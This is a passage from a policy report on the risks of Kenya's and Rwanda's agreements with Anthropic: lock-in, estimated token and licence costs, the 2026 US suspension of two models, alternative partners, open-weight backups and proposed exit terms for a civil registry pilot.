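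Rwanda now has an obvious organisation to check its agreement. *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the government approved a National AI Agency in June 2026, the country's first institution devoted entirely to AI. Because the agency would be checking a deal its own government signed, it would need permission to publish an unflattering result.

There is also a sensible case for Rwanda's agreement. Sofi calls it a calculated bet to attract a big technology partner early, get a reputation as the regional leader and use that to draw further investment. The government also has a $200 million digital programme with money from the World Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, so it relies little on Anthropic's credits to modernise the state. A poorer or less organised ministry making the same bet would have less to fall back on.

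### How free access becomes lock-in

Vendor lock-in is dependence on a supplier that has become hard to leave. It can develop through a series of reasonable decisions. This could happen to the imaginary civil registry described earlier, which wants an assistant to tell visitors which papers to bring.

Anthropic gives the registry free credits, so nobody compares prices. The software firm spends weeks adjusting the instructions until Claude gives good answers in Dholuo, and another model may need different instructions. The firm might also use features that only Anthropic provides, such as Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent as well as the model. Clerks learn how Claude usually responds and which mistakes it typically makes. By the time the credits run out, the registry has closed its old enquiry desk. Its managers can pay Anthropic's price, pay to move to another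 provider, or shut down a service that citizens now expect.

The problem grows with the cost of switching suppliers. Suppose that reprogramming the assistant, repeating the tests in three languages and retraining the clerks would cost $40,000, and that the registry plans three years ahead. That works out to about $13,300 a year, so Anthropic could charge up to that much more than an equally good competitor before switching would save the registry money.

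### What renewal might cost

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists charges per million tokens. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, and Kiswahili usually needs more tokens to say the same thing. If each visitor's question uses 3,000 tokens of input, mostly the registry's rules, and 400 tokens of output, fifty centres handling a total of 5 million questions a year would use 15 billion input tokens and 2 billion output tokens.

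| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Yearly bill in dollars | In shillings, at 129 to the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $2,500 | 0.3 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $50,000 | 6.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $100,000 | 12.9 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $200,000 | 25.8 million |

The most expensive model costs 80 times as much as the cheapest, so the registry's choice of model affects its bill far more than any discount it is likely to negotiate. If Haiku passes the university's tests, the model would cost less than one clerk. If only Sonnet passes, the $13,300 from the earlier calculation would add about 27 per cent to the bill. These figures are rough because Anthropic charges much less for text that repeats across requests, as the registry's rules would, while a model that reasons at length before answering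 produces more output and costs more. With the 40 per cent discount Anthropic gives US government customers, the Sonnet bill would fall to $30,000.

Licences for staff can cost much more. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* lists Pro at $20 a month or $200 a year. At the annual rate, Rwanda's 2,000 licences are worth about $400,000 a year, eight times the registry's Sonnet bill. Licences for 10,000 Kenyan officials would cost $2 million a year, or 258 million shillings. A ministry would normally buy an organisational plan at a different price, but it would still need a budget of roughly that size once the free period ended.

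In Rwanda, teachers' free access will soon start to run out. The education ministry promised graduates one year of access, so a teacher who finished the course in January 2026 would lose it in January 2027, about two years before the memorandum expires. Few teachers could comfortably pay $20 a month. The government will have to pay, persuade Anthropic to extend their access, or let them go back to the free version.

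Prices have been falling. Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025, costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while the much more capable Opus 5.5 costs 73 per cent less. A sudden price rise is therefore a smaller danger for Kenya than a free service becoming popular when nobody has budgeted to continue it.

### When Anthropic or the US government changes the rules

The two models the US government restricted in June went offline very quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, just after midnight in Nairobi. The ban on foreign nationals covered even Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic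 believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the weakness did not justify a recall. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not made the order public.

Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the US government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again before Fable returned worldwide at the end of June. A Kenyan ministry using Fable would have lost it for more than two weeks, and nobody in Nairobi could have appealed.

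Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so the registry's assistant would have been unaffected if it ran on Haiku or Sonnet. Kenya could reduce this risk by using the newest and most powerful model only for tasks a cheaper one can't handle. Kenya's safety testers can't do this, because they most need to test the most powerful models.

Anthropic settled the dispute by agreeing to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. This may make a sudden recall less likely, since the government can object before anyone depends on a model. The testing also gives Washington more influence over which models Kenyans get and when. Bove describes the truce as uneasy. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Kenya had no part in either dispute, but a future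 one could interrupt its services.

Anthropic also changes its own rules, and states that it can change its prices and plans at its own discretion. Gizmodo reported in June that Fable was about to move to pay-as-you-go pricing, and Pro subscribers now have to buy extra credits to use it. A teacher's free Pro licence therefore doesn't include Anthropic's best public model. When it launched Fable 5, the company also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help catch attempts to get around the safeguards. A clinic that had promised to delete patients' data within a few days could not have used Fable without breaking that promise.

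### Kenya's other partners

Kenya does not rely on Anthropic alone. Microsoft is helping to train officials in all 47 counties, and Kenya has a five-year framework with the Hoover Institution on data and policy. *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (Munga, 2026) reports that Kenya also has a partnership with Italy and India to spread AI services.

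These partners give Kenya limited protection against dependence. The Hoover Institution is a research centre and could not replace Anthropic as a supplier of models. Microsoft could, but it also sells Claude through its Foundry cloud service, so a ministry might sign with Microsoft for variety and end up using Claude anyway. Microsoft and Anthropic are both American, so a second contract would help if Anthropic raised its prices but might not if the US government restricted exports again. The partnership with Italy and India could offer more protection against export restrictions, provided that its services don't run on American models.

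A deal with the United States could address the export problem more directly. On 23 June, while Fable was still switched off, Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment proposed that the United States offer Kenya a Technology Prosperity Deal, like those it has with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. It would build on the two governments' 2024 joint statement on AI. Kenya could use the negotiations to ask for advance notice of any restriction, time to move public services to another model, and an exemption for clinics. The existing deals are non-binding, so even well-written terms would be only political promises. The two governments do not appear to have signed one by early December.

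Munga makes the case mainly in terms of American interests. Some US analysts see Kenya as a "swing state", along with Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, where either American or Chinese AI could become established. China's $50 billion pledge to Africa in 2024 included AI projects, and Munga warns that competing systems could become entrenched if the US delays. Entrenchment by either side would be a problem for Kenya, but it can benefit from the competition. While both powers are courting the government, it can ask for a price ceiling or a published contract, and it will have less leverage once it has chosen.

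### Open-weight models and exit terms

Kenya had already endorsed a different approach. On 12 May 2026, African leaders at a summit in Nairobi adopted a declaration calling for a "third path" in digital technology, with less dependence on a few technological powers. The declaration favours African-language models, local datasets, regional data centres and open-weight AI, according to People Daily's *Forward Summit declaration*.

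An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. No company or foreign government can switch off a copy that Kenya already has, or change its price. Kenya could also run the model on computers inside the country, so the Machakos clinic would not have to follow the rules on sending patients' notes abroad. But someone has to pay for those computers and for engineers to maintain them. The models that fit on a phone or tablet also did badly on questions about Kiswahili. Larger models need either rented machines, which may be abroad, or the kind of data centre that is still only planned in Kenya's AI strategy.

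An open-weight model could still be a useful backup for the registry. Twice a year, the registry could test the best one available on the university's questions. If Claude got 95 per cent right and the open-weight model 91, managers would know how much accuracy they would lose by switching, and Anthropic would know they had made the comparison.

The summit declaration and the agreement with Anthropic are compatible, since Kenya can use Claude while it builds alternatives. Kenya's spending will show whether it intends to build them. One inexpensive way to apply the summit's principles would be to have every Claude programme produce something that can be used without Claude, such as recordings in Dholuo or a set of test questions that the state owns.

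The rest of Kenya's protection has to come from the separate agreement for each programme. Before the registry accepted any credits, it could ask for these terms:

- Anthropic states the price after the free period, or at least a ceiling on it.
- It gives six months' notice before retiring a model or changing how it stores data or trains on it.
- The registry owns its instructions, test questions and records, and can export them in ordinary file formats.
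- The software firm shows the assistant working with a second company's model before the pilot expands.
- If a US order cuts off access, Anthropic refunds unused payments and helps the registry move, as far as the order allows.

No contract can stop the US government from issuing an order, but preparation makes leaving cheaper. If these terms cut the cost of moving from $40,000 to $9,000, Anthropic could charge only $3,000 a year extra, down from about $13,300, before the registry had reason to leave. Keeping the assistant compatible with a second model would cost money each year, which might not be worth it for a very small pilot but probably would be for a service in fifty centres.
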